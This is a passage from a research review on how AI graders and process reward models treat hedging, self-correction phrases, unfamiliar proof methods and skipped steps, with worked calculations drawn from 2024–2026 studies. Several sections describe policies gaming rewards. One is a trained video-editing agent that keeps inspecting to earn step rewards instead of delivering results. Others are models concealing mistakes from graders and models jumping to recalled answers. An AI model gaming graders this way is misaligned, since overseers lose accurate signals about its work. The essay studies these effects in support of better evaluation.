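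In the tournament example, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.10 at the mistake, a drop of 89%. If that is enough to trigger the penalty, the corrected solution gets a reward of $1-\gamma$. As long as $\gamma$ is below 1, correcting a mistake is rewarded more than leaving it, and never writing it down is rewarded most. The policy could respond by making fewer mistakes, or by writing out less of the exploration in which mistakes occur.

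A researcher could directly test whether graders reward sounding careful by inserting "Let me check this" into correct solutions, without adding a check, and seeing whether scores rise. Adding a full check would not isolate this effect, because it would also give the grader more evidence that the solution is right.

### A video-editing agent that kept inspecting

Rewards for checking can do harm even when the grader is never shown the words "let me check". Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that can also process images, to edit film trailers. The tasks were to select shots, put them in order, trim them, and add sound and transitions. The last task, called Fine Cut, was the longest. Each step is one turn, in which the model reasons and then calls tools, for instance to look at frames from a clip.

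Gemini 3.8 Flash graded each turn with +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers averaged three such votes. New information relevant to the task, a verified correction or a useful edit earned +1. Routine file operations and checks that found nothing new earned 0, and errors or false claims of verification earned −1. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped to grade the finished work on the two later tasks, while a program scored the selection and ordering tasks. The training formula combined the two kinds of reward:

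$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

$A_i^{\text{out}}$ measures how well attempt $i$ turned out compared with other attempts at the same task, and $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares turn $t$ with the same turn in those other attempts. In one run, the weight $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 for the first 20 updates and fell to zero over the next ten, after which training used only outcome rewards.

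| | Before training | Outcome rewards only | Fixed process weight | Decaying process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Fine Cut score | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Images viewed per attempt | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Reasoning per turn (characters) | 644 | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
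| Turns with a self-correction phrase | 17.7% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |

With a fixed weight on the process reward, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of turns or text before it delivered a result. After update 30, the outcome reward fell while the process reward kept rising. On shot selection, the model scored lower after training than before (0.482 against 0.657). Fine Cut was the exception, since even the fixed process weight did better there than outcome rewards alone.

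The grading rules could favour checking over finishing even though they gave no points for a check that found nothing new, because a film contains a great many frames and each unseen one can provide new information. Suppose that at turn 40, four of eight attempts inspect something new and earn +1, while the other four save their finished selection and earn 0 for a routine file operation. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.53, so the process advantage is about +0.94 for inspecting and −0.94 for saving. At a weight of 0.5, this adds 0.47 for inspecting and subtracts 0.47 for saving. The outcome reward has to outweigh this difference before finishing becomes the better choice.

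The judge can't have caused the growth in self-correction phrases by rewarding them directly, because it saw the model's actions and the tools' output but not the model's private reasoning. The phrases were also most frequent in the run where the process reward had faded to zero. Much of the increase may reflect longer reasoning. Zhao and colleagues counted a turn once if it contained any phrase from a list that included "wait", "let me recheck" and "should have", and a longer turn has more chances to match. The share of such turns was 89% higher in the decaying run than in the outcome-only run, but only about 13% higher relative to the amount of reasoning. A match also doesn't mean that the model found or fixed an error.

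The study is good evidence that step rewards can encourage useful inspection early in training and excessive inspection later. It is weaker evidence of how much the decay schedule helps in general, because the researchers trained one model once with each method and repeated only the evaluation. Outcome rewards alone did slightly better than the decay schedule on two of the four tasks.

### When doubt is accurate

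A grader that ignored hedges would avoid the bias but miss useful information. If a writer has a 40% chance of being wrong, "This is probably 12" is better than "This is 12" because the reader then knows to check. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people decided whether to rely on an AI system's answers about capital cities. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, they made the right decision 97% of the time. When five early answers were confident but wrong, they made the right decision only 86% of the time in later rounds, even though the hedging was accurate again.

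Fein and colleagues propose a ranking that a good grader should follow. If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ an expression of uncertainty, the rewards should satisfy

$$r(C) \geq r(C+U) \geq r(I+U) \geq r(I)$$

A hedge then costs something when the claim is right and gains something when it is wrong. Call the cost $c = r(C) - r(C+U)$ and the gain $g = r(I+U) - r(I)$. A writer whose claim has a probability $q$ of being right gets a higher expected score by hedging when $(1-q)\,g > q\,c$, or

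$$q < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If a hedge lowers a right answer's score by 0.2 and raises a wrong answer's score by 0.3, hedging raises the expected score when the writer is less than 60% sure. If a hedge doesn't lower the score of right answers, it raises the expected score whenever the answer might be wrong, and a policy would learn to hedge everything. If a hedge lowers the score of both right and wrong answers, it never raises the expected score. The four newer reward models were close to this last case on school maths, where they scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged one at least 94% of the time.

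The bias is partly removable. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain versions of the same answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then subtracted this component from the activation $h$ of each new answer:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top} h)\,p$$

When the component was removed completely ($\alpha = 1$), a hedged correct maths answer beat a plain wrong one 51% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% to 47% before. The models' preference for plain wording also began to depend on whether they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. They preferred the plain version of a correct maths answer in 60% to 74% of cases when they had, and in 40% to 61% when they had not.

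Fein and colleagues also tested stated confidence by labelling responses "low", "medium" or "high", adapting an experiment by Leng and colleagues that used ratings from 0 to 10. They measured whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer itself. The correlation ranged from about zero to 0.35. Fully removing the preference for particular confidence labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it in two others, probably because this also removed useful information. Some whole-answer graders therefore reward accurate confidence to a limited extent, although this test compares the stated confidence with the grader's knowledge, not with the writer's real chance of error.

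Whether any step grader rewards accurate hedges is an open question. Labels that mark a step only as right or wrong give a grader no reason to, since "It takes 36 matches" and "It probably takes 36 matches" should both count as right. Rollout labels might reward them by accident, if a hedge prompts the completer to check the claim. Suppose that hedging a wrong claim raises the completer's success rate from 10% to 25%, while hedging a right one lowers it from 90% to 85%. With soft labels, hedging adds 0.15 to a wrong claim's score and takes 0.05 from a right one's, so it raises the expected score when the writer is less than 75% sure. With hard labels and eight rollouts, hedging would raise a wrong claim's chance of a positive label from 57% to 90%, while a right claim would get one almost always, with or without the hedge. Hedging would then have almost no downside, and a PRM that learned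 these labels would reward it far too often.

The video-editing judge's rules come closer to the proposed ranking. The judge deducted a point for a false claim of verification and gave 0 for an honest status update without new progress. The model therefore has a reason not to claim certainty it lacks, but it earns nothing for saying how unsure it is.

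## Whether graders mark down unfamiliar methods

The simplest way grading can favour conventional methods is by awarding points for using them. *Reference-anchored grading* scores a solution by how closely it matches a model solution or a list of expected steps, so it does this whenever the reference is a standard solution.

### Points for covering the expected steps

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, wrote such a rule for human annotators. They collected 150 maths problems and gave each a skeleton, a list of two to ten steps that they considered necessary for a correct solution. Three annotators then scored language models' solutions out of ten. If a solution covers $M$ of the $N$ listed steps, its score is

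$$7 \cdot \frac{M}{N} + 3 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] - \text{penalties}$$

The penalties are up to one point each for redundancy, an early error and a lack of rigour. A correct solution that uses another method and covers only two of the six listed steps gets 2.3 + 3 = 5.3 points before penalties. A solution that follows the expected method, gets the first five steps right, but makes an error in the sixth and ends with a wrong answer gets 5.8 points for the steps. It loses 0.2 for the late error, which leaves 5.6, more than the correct solution gets.

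Solutions may differ from the skeleton in wording and length, but the guidelines have no rule for a valid solution that uses a different method. An annotator could count an equivalent step as covered, but annotators have no instruction to do so.

Calling the listed steps necessary assumes that every correct solution goes through them. The tournament problem has no such steps, because counting rounds and counting losers have only the answer in common. If the skeleton were the seven-line standard solution, the one-line solution would cover at most the total and score 4 out of 10. The round-by-round solution would lose the points instead if the skeleton were built on counting losers. The grading therefore favours whichever method the reference uses, which is usually but not always the conventional one.

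The researchers also automated the grading. Gemini 3 Pro judges each step against the skeleton, and a formula averages the verdicts and makes deductions, including one for having more or fewer steps than the reference. If $r$ is the difference in the number of steps, divided by the number in the reference, this deduction is $4re^r$, multiplied by 1.5 for solutions shorter than the reference and capped at three points. With a six-step reference, a four-step solution loses 2.8 points and an eight-step solution loses 1.9. A different method will often take a different number of steps, so it can lose points even if Gemini accepts every step.

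Of the 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 scored three points or less under this system, not counting points for the answer. Zheng and colleagues call these lucky guesses. Some probably are, but a valid solution that used an unfamiliar method could also score this low.

They also had Gemini grade the steps without the skeleton, using only the problem and the correct answer. These grades agreed better with the annotators' grades. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.608 without the skeleton and 0.436 with it. This is surprising because the annotators were told to count skeleton steps. The researchers suspect that Gemini recognised valid alternative routes better when it had no skeleton to compare them with. The deductions may also explain part of the gap, since they lowered the skeleton-based scores by about three points, and weighted kappa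 falls when one grader scores consistently lower than another.

### Points for approaching a reference solution

The Path Faithfulness Reward, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *P2S*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, has no list of steps to cover. It rewards a step for making the rest of a reference solution more probable. Let $q$ be the question, $p_i$ the solution up to step $i$, and $s_t$ the reference solution from point $t$ onwards. If $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to a text, the reward for step $i$ is

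$$r_i = \max_t \left[\log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_i) - \log \pi(s_t \mid q, p_{\text{masked}})\right]$$

The second term uses a masked version of the solution so far, so a step gets no credit for a continuation that was likely anyway. The maximum lets a step connect with any later part of the reference, so skipping ahead doesn't in itself lower the reward. The last step is instead rewarded with the log-probability of the correct answer.

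Suppose the reference counts round by round, and its remaining lines have a log-probability of −20 with the masked text. After "Round one has 18 matches", this might rise to −12, for a reward of 8. After "Count the losers instead of the matches", it might reach only −19, for a reward of 1. Both steps are sound, and the difference in reward comes entirely from the choice of reference.

The harm to unfamiliar methods is probably smaller than this example suggests. The training program uses the reward only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. If any answer is right, the program scores answers only on whether they are correct, so a correct solution by an unusual method doesn't have to resemble the reference. The reward can still discourage a promising but failed attempt at an unusual method, because a failed attempt closer to the reference scores higher.

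The policy also writes the reference itself. It is given the correct answer and produces several solutions, and the program keeps the one that makes that answer most probable. The reward therefore favours methods the policy can already produce when it has the answer, whether or not a textbook would use them. Zhong and colleagues gave later steps more weight than early ones, which they intended as a grace period for exploration.

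On a reading comprehension test that involves arithmetic and sorting, average accuracy was 70.7% with the reward and 68.4% without it. The method also did better than competing methods on medical questions. These results measure the answers, so they don't show whether the policy used fewer methods.

### Alternative proofs, with and without a reference

Olympiad proofs are a better test of the grader, because experts can accept a valid proof by any method and their marks can be compared with the grader's. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that language models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. The experts had a marking scheme for each problem, but were told to treat it as a guide and to credit valid methods that departed from it.

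The researchers then compared the experts' marks with those of six language models. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate of the six. A positive bias means o3's marks were too high.

| Material given to o3 | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

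Reference material lowered o3's marks overall, mainly for bad proofs. Without it, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many to proofs that the experts had marked 0 to 2. For proofs that the experts had marked 5 to 7, o3 gave 0.8 points more with the material than without it. If the material often made o3 reject valid alternative methods, good proofs as a group should have lost marks.

Graders could still have penalised a minority of the good proofs despite the average gain of 0.8 points. That average would result if a fifth of the proofs used an alternative route and lost one point each, while the others gained 1.25 each.

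Ma and colleagues also varied the instructions while giving graders both kinds of material. Under the flexible version, graders could give equal credit to valid alternatives, and under the strict version they had to penalise any deviation from the marking scheme.

| Grader | Error: flexible → strict | Bias: flexible → strict |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 → 1.10 | −0.01 → −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 → 1.23 | +0.63 → +0.32 |
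| o4-mini | 1.37 → 1.27 | +0.76 → +0.40 |

Strict instructions lowered all three graders' marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This made o3's marks less accurate, because they had been about right on average. The other two graders had been too generous, so the drop brought their marks closer to the experts'. A developer who chose instructions by overall accuracy would pick the strict version for these weaker graders, even if it took marks from valid alternative proofs, because it also removed undeserved marks from bad proofs. The averages cover all the proofs, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from each kind.

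Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which their final o3-based grader had disagreed with the experts. The grader sometimes overmarked proofs that copied the structure of the marking scheme, which is a bias towards the expected route. It also overmarked proofs that used sophisticated frameworks, such as custom transformations, even when their central claims were false. Unusual methods can evidently raise a proof's mark as well as lower it. Unfamiliar methods were not among the common causes of undermarking, which were early missteps in otherwise correct proofs, double penalties for one flaw and demands for excessive justification.

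An obvious way to avoid depending on one reference solution is to use several. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected many solutions to each problem from the Art of Problem Solving forum and had Gemini 2.5 Pro group them by similarity. To grade a proof, Gemini picks the group most similar to it and uses that group to design a marking scheme. In one version, a proof earns points for reaching milestones, and proving an equivalent statement also counts.

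| Grading method | Average error, IMO shortlist problems | Average error, 2025 competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Closest reference, no marking scheme | 1.58 | 2.27 |
| Closest reference and milestones | 1.20 | 1.26 |

The improvement came mainly from better partial credit. On the shortlist problems, every grading method gave 6 or 7 points out of 7 to the proofs that experts judged fully correct. This is the best evidence in these studies that graders don't heavily penalise valid alternative proofs, with or without a reference. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had also written all 90 shortlist proofs, so their methods were probably familiar to it. Mahdavi and colleagues don't report how many of the correct proofs differed from the forum solutions. If a proof used a method not posted on the forum, Gemini would still have to match it to the nearest group.

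They also point out that it is hard for a model to give fair partial credit for an approach it can't complete itself, even if it can solve the problem another way. In their data, the grader without a reference was too generous to incomplete proofs, so on average this difficulty led to extra marks rather than the penalty one might expect for unfamiliar methods.

A reference doesn't guarantee strict grading either. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), o3-mini and Claude 3.7 had a marking scheme and a verified solution but still inflated the scores of olympiad proofs by a factor of up to 22. Those models are old now, but the result shows that a weak grader may fail to use the reference at all.

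*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, both with a reference solution and marking scheme and without either. Its 48 human-curated solutions can't show whether graders mark down unfamiliar methods, because the researchers made them by inserting errors into reference solutions. This gave them precise control over the mistakes, but the solutions still start from the reference method. Inserting errors into unusual valid proofs in the same way would separate the effect of the method on grades from the effect of the errors.

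### Valid proofs that graders rejected

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes one type of wrongful rejection, in which a grader rejects a formulation equivalent to the expected one. In its example, a grader rejected a valid proof that generated the Borel σ-algebra, a standard collection of sets of real numbers, from closed intervals instead of the expected open ones. Both give the same collection. Using closed intervals is not unusual, so a grader that makes this mistake could have more trouble with a proof that uses an unfamiliar method.

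*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports how graders judged 11 valid research-level proofs. Several baseline graders, including one that checked the proofs sentence by sentence, repeatedly rejected some of them, inventing gaps or objecting to standard notation. A stricter step-by-step system accepted eight of the 11 and found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs. It didn't accept the other three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions of the field. It accepted one of these three when the researchers gave it a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. The sample is too small to show how common such mistakes are, since three failures in 11 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 61%.

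*QEDBENCH* (2026) included some problems that asked for a proof of a false statement. One asked solvers to prove that a network has a unique minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point) if and only if it has two properties. Advanced models gave a valid counterexample showing that one of the properties isn't necessary, but language models acting as judges marked them down for it. One judge agreed that the counterexample was mathematically accurate, but objected that the task was to prove the statement.

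The judges made the opposite mistake on an algebra problem that was also false. The solvers invented algebraic facts to "prove" the statement, and nearly every judge gave them 0.9 out of 1, while human evaluators gave them zero. In both cases, the judges favoured the expected kind of answer over the true one. But these cases are about refusing a task, not completing it by an unfamiliar method. A judge that takes instructions literally might penalise a refusal and still accept an unusual proof of a true statement.

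Sometimes the instructions restrict the method. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), the prompt allows models to use general theorems only if they are well known, and warns of a grade of zero for breaking such rules. The labelers for PRM800K had a similar rule against obscure theorems. These rules make sense because a grader may be unable to confirm that an obscure theorem exists, but they also mean that a valid proof can fail because the grader doesn't know a theorem it uses.

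### Exploration during training

Step rewards could also make a policy less likely to try unfamiliar methods. He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, warn that too much emphasis on process rewards may suppress trial and error, reflection and self-correction. *Smarter Not Harder* lists suppressed exploration as a limitation of existing generative PRMs, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict. The two papers shouldn't count as independent support, because they are probably versions of one work. They describe the same algorithm, TP-GRPO, and test it on models of the same sizes.

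The proposed fix makes process rewards small when a problem is hard for the policy. An evaluator model divides each correct solution into correct passages and wrong turns. A correct passage keeps the ordinary advantage for a right answer, while a wrong turn loses

$$r^{\text{correct}} = \alpha \cdot (\text{share of attempts with the right answer})$$

The table shows how this works with eight attempts and $\alpha = 0.5$, a value chosen for illustration.

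| Attempts with the right answer | Advantage of a correct passage | Advantage of a wrong turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | −0.50 |

When the policy rarely solves a problem, training reinforces a wrong turn that eventually leads to the answer almost as strongly as it reinforces the correct reasoning. Once the policy solves the problem reliably, training discourages the wrong turn. If an attempt ends in a wrong answer, the method penalises only the passages that the final answer relied on.

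This could help unfamiliar methods for another reason. In a correct solution, the evaluator finds wrong turns mainly from the writer's signals, such as "wait" or "I made a mistake". It doesn't have to solve the problem, so an unusual passage that the writer never retracts has a better chance of passing. When He and colleagues replaced their evaluator with each of two weaker ones, the trained model's average accuracy on four sets of problems hardly changed (51.6% with the original, 51.3% and 51.1% with the weaker ones). But if the model starts counting losers, expresses doubt and goes back to counting rounds, the evaluator may classify a sound idea as a wrong turn.

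In the main test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with this method on 700 problems averaged 50.1% over five sets of problems. A model trained only on answers averaged 49.6% after 4,250 problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 67.2% and 65.3%. This is reasonable evidence that models can learn from fewer problems with this training method. But accuracy doesn't measure how many ways of solving a problem a model tries, so these results aren't evidence that other process rewards suppress unfamiliar methods or that this one preserves them.

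### When a lower score is a sound prediction

People can also give lower scores to unfamiliar work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The researchers think this reflects the limits of people's ability to evaluate new ideas. But some of the lower scores may have been deserved, because randomly assigning evaluators doesn't make novel and familiar proposals equally good.

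Automated graders may also be right to score unusual solutions lower if those solutions are wrong more often. Suppose that 80% of standard solutions and 40% of unusual ones are correct. The grader reads a solution whose working is three times as likely to appear in a correct solution as in a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the solution has a 92% chance of being correct if it is standard and a 67% chance if it is unusual. Both estimates are unbiased given what the grader knows.

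The gap should shrink as the grader gets better at checking the working. If the working were 100 times as likely to appear in a correct solution as in an incorrect one, the two probabilities would be 99.8% and 98.5%. A large gap even when solutions are clearly written and easy to check would suggest that the grader isn't checking the working properly, perhaps because it learned the gap from biased rollout labels.

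To measure the cost to sound work, one has to look only at valid solutions and compare how often the grader rejects each kind:

$$\Delta = P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{valid, unusual}) - P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{valid, standard})$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that valid unusual solutions are at a disadvantage, even if every score is a sound prediction. In the first example, a grader that accepts only solutions it gives at least a 70% chance of being correct would accept the valid standard solution and reject the valid unusual one. The scores are sound if they match the share of solutions that are correct for each kind of method. For example, about 67% of the solutions scored 0.67 should be correct.

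None of the proof-grading studies discussed here reports $\Delta$ or separates unfamiliarity from difficulty and error. The fairest comparison would use two valid proofs of each problem, one standard and one unusual, of similar length and with equally explicit working. Otherwise a grader might reject more of the unusual proofs because people turn to unusual methods on harder problems. If the true rejection rates were 10% and 20%, a comparison of unpaired proofs would need about 200 valid proofs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

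## Whether graders mark down skipped steps

A fair comparison of methods needs equally explicit working, because graders may also react to what a writer leaves out. Take the usual proof that √2 is irrational, which means that it is not a ratio of whole numbers:

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Then p² = 2q².
2. So p² is even, and therefore p is even.
3. Write p = 2k. Then q² = 2k², so q is even too, which contradicts line 1.

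Line 2 doesn't explain why a number with an even square must itself be even. Most readers can supply the reason, which is that an odd number times itself is odd. The move is sound, so the line is a leap. Now compare a shorter version:

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Then p² = 2q².
2. No such whole numbers exist, so √2 is irrational.

The second line is again true, but it leaves out the whole proof. This is a *gap*, a missing justification that the argument needs and the reader can't easily supply. Someone who remembers the proof could supply it, so whether an omission is a gap depends on the reader.

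The wording of a step often doesn't show whether it is valid. "p² is divisible by 4, so p is divisible by 4" reads just like line 2 of the first proof, but it is false when p = 2. Anyone who accepted it could use it to reach the false conclusion that √4 is irrational.

A grader therefore has to fill in the skipped step itself, and a weak grader will often fail. Suppose that 70% of skipped steps are leaps and 30% are gaps, which no grader can fill. If a strong grader can fill 95% of the leaps, about 90% of the steps it can't fill are gaps, so it has good reason to reject them. If a weak grader can fill only half of the leaps, just 46% of the steps it can't fill are gaps, so it must either reject half of the sound leaps or let gaps through.

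How a PRM treats skipped steps depends partly on how its training data was labelled. Under the rules for PRM800K, a step was bad if checking it took paper and pencil, which penalises difficult leaps as well as gaps. Rollout labels hardly penalise either. If a solution to the tournament problem opens with "It takes 36 matches" and gives no reason, the completer already has the right number. Most of its continuations will end in 36, so the step gets the same good label whether it was a lucky guess or a sound leap.

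Unsupported jumps of this kind are a real problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) describes "Miracle Steps", in which a model jumps to the correct output without a valid derivation. The paper's experiments link these steps to the model recalling the answer. A grader that never penalised omissions would reward them.

### Brief human solutions in a benchmark

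The maths section of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, pairs a correct solution by a person with an incorrect one by GPT-4. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) points out that people often skip steps, so the correct solutions tend to be shorter. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that the correct solutions have consistently fewer steps than the incorrect ones.

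*AceMath* (2024) reports that accuracy on these pairs had passed 95%, although a reward model that strongly penalised skipped steps should do badly on them. The paper suggests that the difference in style may partly explain the high accuracy. Reward models could get many pairs right by preferring whichever solution looks short and human-written.

To remove this clue, Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH, in which GPT-4 rewrote the correct solutions. A reward model has to rank the correct solution to each problem above nine incorrect ones by various models, and most reward models did so on about 30% of the problems or fewer. Much of the drop comes from the stricter test. A model that wins 95% of single comparisons would win all nine only 63% of the time if they were independent. The rest of the drop could reflect the loss of the clue or more convincing wrong solutions.

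Kim and colleagues found that a small OpenAssistant model near the top of RewardBench scored lower on RewardMATH than the model at the bottom of RewardBench. This suggests that some reward models did well on RewardBench by responding to the style of the solutions rather than checking them.

Neither benchmark compares a brief correct solution with a fuller correct one, so neither measures whether graders mark down skipped steps. RewardBench does show that a correct solution with skipped steps can still score higher than a wrong one, at least with reward models from 2024.

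### Filling in the missing steps

*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies "thought leaps", places where a worked solution omits one or more intermediate steps. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers randomly deleted steps from school-level maths solutions, always keeping the final step with the answer. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, on the shortened solutions.

| Steps deleted from each training solution | Accuracy on school problems after 200 training steps | Best accuracy during training |
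|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| One | 62.8% | 66.6% |
| Two | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| Three | 39.8% | 48.4% |
| All but the final step | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The researchers then trained a model called CoT-Bridge to find and fill omissions. They made its training examples by deleting up to three steps from complete solutions, and left a fifth of the solutions intact so that it would learn when to add nothing. CoT-Bridge added an average of nearly two steps per solution to two existing collections. Models trained on the expanded collections scored an average of 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points higher on six sets of maths problems.

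Extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, inserting steps where CoT-Bridge found an omission raised average accuracy by about 3.4 points on both collections. Inserting steps at random positions raised it by 1.8 points on one and 0.6 on the other.

These results concern training, and a solution can be poor training material without deserving a lower mark. The same researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 compare the original and expanded solutions side by side and score each out of 10. On 1,000 pairs from each collection, the expanded solutions averaged 8.44 against 7.85 for the originals in one collection and 8.22 against 7.49 in the other.

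One example problem is to find how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated sum. The original solution notes that the sums run from 2 to 16 and concludes that 15 + 1 = 16 throws are enough, without explaining why there are 15 possible sums. R1 graded the reasoning as correct but gave it 7, while a version that included the step 16 − 2 + 1 = 15 got 10. The lower score had some justification, since a reader might subtract 2 from 16 and expect 14 sums.

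R1 clearly marked down a correct leap here, but it had been instructed to look for reasoning "free of major logical leaps" and for detailed intermediate calculations. It might have deducted less, or nothing, if asked only whether the solution was correct.

The researchers also used a trained PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, but only to score the inserted steps. Most of these scored above 0.9 (95% in one collection and 84% in the other). To measure a penalty for leaps, one would have to score the step that comes after the omission, with and without the missing material. If $m$ is a dispensable step between steps $k$ and $k+1$, the penalty is

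$$R(p, \tau_{1:k}, m, \tau_{k+1}) - R(p, \tau_{1:k}, \tau_{k+1})$$

where each term is the PRM's score for step $k+1$. Published measurements of this difference are hard to find. The shortened solutions that Tiwari and colleagues tested come fairly close, and their scores barely fell, but that edit removed words and kept every operation. CoT-Bridge's expanded solutions would provide plenty of pairs, provided that someone first checked which of the inserted steps a competent reader could do without.

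### A penalty for uneven scores

Some training methods would penalise a leap more heavily than the PRM itself does. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, introduce PROGRS, which lowers a solution's process score when the PRM's confidence changes abruptly between nearby steps. It divides the solution into groups of three steps. If $\mu$ is the mean score in a group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the group gets (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

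$$\mu\left(0.4 + 0.6\, e^{-2\sigma/\mu}\right)$$

The solution's process score is the average over its groups. The formula has these effects on some possible groups:

| PRM scores in the group | Mean | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.66, 0.66, 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

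If the PRM gives a correct leap 0.6 and the steps around it 0.9, the group scores no better than three doubtful steps. In a six-step solution, the leap would lower the average by 0.05 without the penalty and by 0.12 with it. The last two rows show that, after two doubtful steps, a convincing third step gives the group a lower score than a third doubtful one would.

All of this is an inference from the formula, because Rezaei Ravari and colleagues did not test correct leaps. It also assumes that the PRM scores the leap lower than the neighbouring steps. If the PRM gives them all 0.9, PROGRS deducts nothing.

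PROGRS adds the process score to a separate advantage for getting the answer right. For wrong solutions, it first subtracts the average process score of all the wrong solutions to the same problem, so that they get no bonus as a group. Correct solutions keep their full process score, including any deduction for a leap. When every solution to a problem is correct, only the process scores distinguish them, so training favours the ones with fewer leaps.

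The penalty improved accuracy. When the researchers removed it and kept everything else the same, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 1.0 to 8.5 points lower on each of six problem sets. The penalty also made solutions 2% to 13% longer on every set. The policy may have learned to write out steps it would otherwise have skipped, but it might equally have added checks or taken longer routes.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues see unstable scores as a sign of reasoning that is confident in places but unsound. A sudden drop in score is probably more often due to an error than to a leap, especially when the solution's answer is wrong. A developer could apply the penalty only to solutions with wrong answers, which would spare correct leaps but also lucky guesses.

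### How mathematicians treat omissions

Mathematicians don't apply one fixed standard either. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, four professors marked proofs of elementary theorems out of 10. Their marks differed by three points or more on at least four of the seven proofs. R1's three-point deduction for the dice solution is no larger than these differences.

Mathematicians can also disagree about whether a proof is valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof in undergraduate calculus, and the verdicts were far from unanimous. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

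Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found more agreement. They asked 94 mathematicians about the validity of five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods of inference. So the disagreement Inglis and colleagues found may be unusual for ordinary proofs. Both studies measured judgments of validity in general, so neither shows how often mathematicians reject sound inferences that skip steps.

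Readers also consider who wrote the proof. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, gave nine mathematicians six arguments that supposedly came from either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author, and most accepted the arguments they attributed to a colleague. Considering the author is a sensible way to guess whether the writer could justify a skipped step, since a colleague can probably supply the missing reason, while a student may not know that one is needed.

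It is less clear what a grader should assume about a language model. The same model can skip a step because it is trivial or because it recalled the answer without deriving it. Treating the model as a student is safer, but it then loses marks even when the skipped step is sound.

### Legibility and its cost

The best argument for penalising skipped steps is that people and weaker models may have to check a stronger model's work, and they can follow only what it writes out. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this idea at OpenAI on school maths problems. They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check.

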